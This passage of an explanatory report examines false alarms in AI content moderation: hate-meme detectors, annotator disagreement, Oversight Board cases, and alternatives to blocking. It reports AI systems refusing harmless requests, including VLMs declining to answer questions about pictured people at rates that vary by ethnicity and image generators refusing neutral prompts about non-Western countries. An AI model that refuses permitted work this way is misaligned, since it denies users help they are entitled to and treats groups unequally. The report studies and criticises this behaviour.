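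Everyday users would have met fewer refusals than this, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. Some of the prompts may not have been entirely harmless. A panel of three VLMs judged 13.5% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from the harmless discrimination prompts to be harmful. Newer generators have since replaced most of these models.

Models can also refuse more often for some groups than for others. *VISTA* (2026) counted how often six VLMs declined to answer questions about people in pictures. Four rarely declined, but Qwen2-VL did so for 50.8% of Asian people, 36.6% of white people and 35.4% of Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision ranged from 64.7% for Asian people to 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. A model can be right to decline to judge someone by their appearance, but the person's ethnicity shouldn't change how often it declines.

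Image generators also refuse some harmless requests. In the test by Dai and colleagues, Nano Banana 2 refused many race prompts, including a neutral one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL·E 3 refused mainly political prompts, and more of them when they concerned non-Western countries. Imagen 3 refused none of the same prompts.

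### Satire, history and speech that answers hate

Detectors also flag harmless finished memes, but relating the text to the picture can reduce these errors. In *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026*, Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari (2026) trained detectors on about 1,000 memes in Nepali and related languages. A text-only version wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless memes. A version that related the text to the picture flagged 27%, with almost the same recall for hate (67% against 69%).

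The exact size of that gain is doubtful. Wagle and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 72% for the text-only detector, but it can't exceed 69% if the detector was right about 59% of harmless memes and 69% of hateful ones. They attribute about half of the better detector's false alarms to political satire, where it detected the hostility in a picture but not the joke.

Filters can wrongly flag history lessons for a related reason, though measured rates are hard to find. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a meme joking about the Holocaust that LLaVA flagged because it contained a photograph of Nazi soldiers. The label was right, but the same reasoning would flag a school textbook page with a similar photograph. They also list oversensitivity to single words about race, religion or gender as a recurring cause of error. This may explain why GPT-4o mini refused a harmless caption about Indian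 independence in Selvanayagam and Kurti's test.

The best evidence on counter-speech, which quotes or mocks hate to oppose it, comes from text. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. All five tended to overblock counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, and posts related to LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people, while missing implicit hate that named no group. A filter that relies on group names makes both errors, so changing its threshold reduces one but increases the other.

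Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with pride. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing such words. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so operators can't assume that a model will apply a policy's exception for reclaimed language.

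### Rude or intolerant?

All of these error rates depend on someone's judgment of which items are harmless, and people often disagree. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) argue that the single label "hateful" mixes up tone and content. They relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for incivility and intolerance. An uncivil meme is rude, disrespectful or dismissive. An intolerant meme threatens democracy or pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for segregation, violent speech or stereotypes that disqualify a group.

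| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

A filter that reacts to rudeness would wrongly flag the 13% and miss the 6%. The dataset's original hate label matched intolerance for 89% of the memes and incivility for 80%. But only 35% of the memes showing political intolerance, such as calls to eliminate political opponents, had the hate label, because the dataset's definition of hate covers traits such as race and religion but not political views.

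Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled the memes. The experts agreed on 88% of memes for incivility and 90% for intolerance. Corrected for chance, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.77 and 0.78. Each expert's kappa with the non-expert was only 0.37 to 0.42. The experts met to align their interpretations and then relabelled memes they had disagreed on, which may have raised their score. Moderators who have had some training but didn't help write the definitions may label more like the non-expert.

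Herrmann and colleagues then compared models on the old and new labels. They trained the two open models on each set and used GPT-5.1 without extra training.

| Model | Label | Harmless memes flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |
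| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 21% | 16% |

With the new labels, the open models missed far fewer harmful memes but flagged more harmless ones. Herrmann and colleagues welcome this as a better balance between the two errors. It would be a poor balance on a platform where one meme in 1,000 is harmful. LLaVA would go from about 40 wrong flags for each correct one to nearly 190, and Qwen from about 95 to 140. (The comparison also changes what counts as harmful, so the models' behaviour may not explain all of the difference.)

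Training on both kinds of label looks more promising. It raised Qwen's accuracy at detecting hate from 77% to 82%, although Herrmann and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors were false alarms rather than misses. Separate labels also let a platform decide openly whether to act on rude memes, intolerant ones or only those that are both.

Adding annotators won't necessarily produce one correct label. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, Republican raters applied the label "hate speech" more often than other political groups did. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), the source of Chance and Chang's 300 posts, found that attitudes to reclaimed language vary within the communities that use it. A majority vote hides such disagreement, so a detector trained on the result learns a narrow majority's label as if everyone had agreed.

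The choice of raters also affects which misses a test can reveal. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), ShieldGemma labelled 25% of a set of generated pictures unsafe, close to the 24% labelled unsafe by raters applying a company-style policy. But the safety classifiers missed many pictures that a more diverse group of raters identified as biased.

### Should platforms remove ambiguous memes?

In February 2026, Meta's Oversight Board overturned the company's decisions to leave up two posts, in *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*. CyberWell (2026), which supported the ruling, describes the posts as racist abuse of Black people through monkey emojis. A monkey emoji is harmless in most posts, so a platform that required an openly hateful word or symbol would miss such abuse. The Board told Meta to audit the data that trains its automated systems and to keep adding new examples.

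An AI-made picture led to a similar case in June. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) describes a Facebook post showing a Jewish man and the devil laughing together, with a caption accusing Jewish people of blackmailing politicians. Meta left the post up at first but removed it after the Board drew attention to it.

The same Board has also argued for free expression. In 2024, Meta removed an edited film poster that showed Kamala Harris and Tim Walz as the two fools from *Dumb and Dumber* (TheWrap, *Facebook Oversight Board Unblocks Harris-Walz ‘Dumb and Dumber’ Meme as Political Satire*). The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) called the image commonplace satire and warned that such removals could weaken people's ability to criticise politicians, especially during an election. The communication researcher Rossini,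 whose work Herrmann and colleagues build on, argues more broadly that rude speech can be part of productive political debate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presented the company's more limited use of automated systems as a way to "allow more speech".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The film poster mocked two candidates, and Meta had removed it under its bullying rules, so a person can defend it and still want racist emojis taken down. Rossini's argument supports allowing a rude tone, but not an intolerant message presented as a joke. The main disagreement is over memes whose target or intention is unclear even to a careful reader. Removing them all would silence some members of the groups Meta wants to protect, who use the same images to mock their attackers, but leaving them all up would encourage people to keep their hate vague.

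Individual cases can't settle this, because each side can always find a bad mistake of the kind it fears. Oversight Board (2026) again asks Meta for a way to compare its accuracy across languages and regions. If the comparison counted misses and wrong removals separately, it would show which error was more common in each language and region.

### Responses short of blocking

A second check on flagged items is the most direct way to reduce false alarms. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) describes this for text labelling in general. A first model flags anything that might qualify, and a second reviews only the flagged items and can overturn the label. If the first check has recall $r_1$ and FPR $f_1$, and the second keeps a share $r_2$ of the hateful flags and $f_2$ of the harmless ones, then

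$$\text{recall}=r_1r_2,\qquad \text{FPR}=f_1f_2.$$

If the second check kept 90% of the session monitor's correct flags and 10% of its wrong ones, precision would rise from 5% to about 33%, while recall would fall from 97.3% to 87.6%. The second model would run on only 1.9% of sessions. But the gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both wrongly flag satire, the second won't remove those false alarms. It also can't recover anything the first check missed, so the first needs a low flagging threshold.

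Human review of flagged posts works in the same way and can add knowledge that a model lacks. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing the monitor's flags from a million sessions would take about 160 hours, and reviewing the rewriting method's flags from a million pictures would take about 15. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* found that a majority of three reviewers gave measurably different results from a single reviewer, so one person's decision is a weak standard for a disputed meme. To reduce misses too, reviewers would have to check some posts that the filter passed, or posts that users reported.

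A warning screen makes each false alarm less harmful because people can still open the post, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate. The operator can then flag more borderline items, so fewer hateful memes go unflagged. However, anyone who wants to see a hateful meme still can, and a warning on a harmless picture of a minority group may itself be insulting.

Reducing a post's distribution, such as by keeping it out of recommendations, also does less harm than deletion when the alarm is false. It limits a hateful meme's audience more than a warning does, though followers can still see and copy the meme. Someone whose harmless post loses its audience may never find out why, so the platform would need to notify them and offer an appeal to uncover the mistake.

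An image generator can rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it. Cheng and colleagues tried this on harmless prompts in two other categories, sexual content and illegal activities. In the illegal activities category, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so many users would have received a picture they hadn't asked for. Showing users the new wording before generating the image would at least let them correct it.
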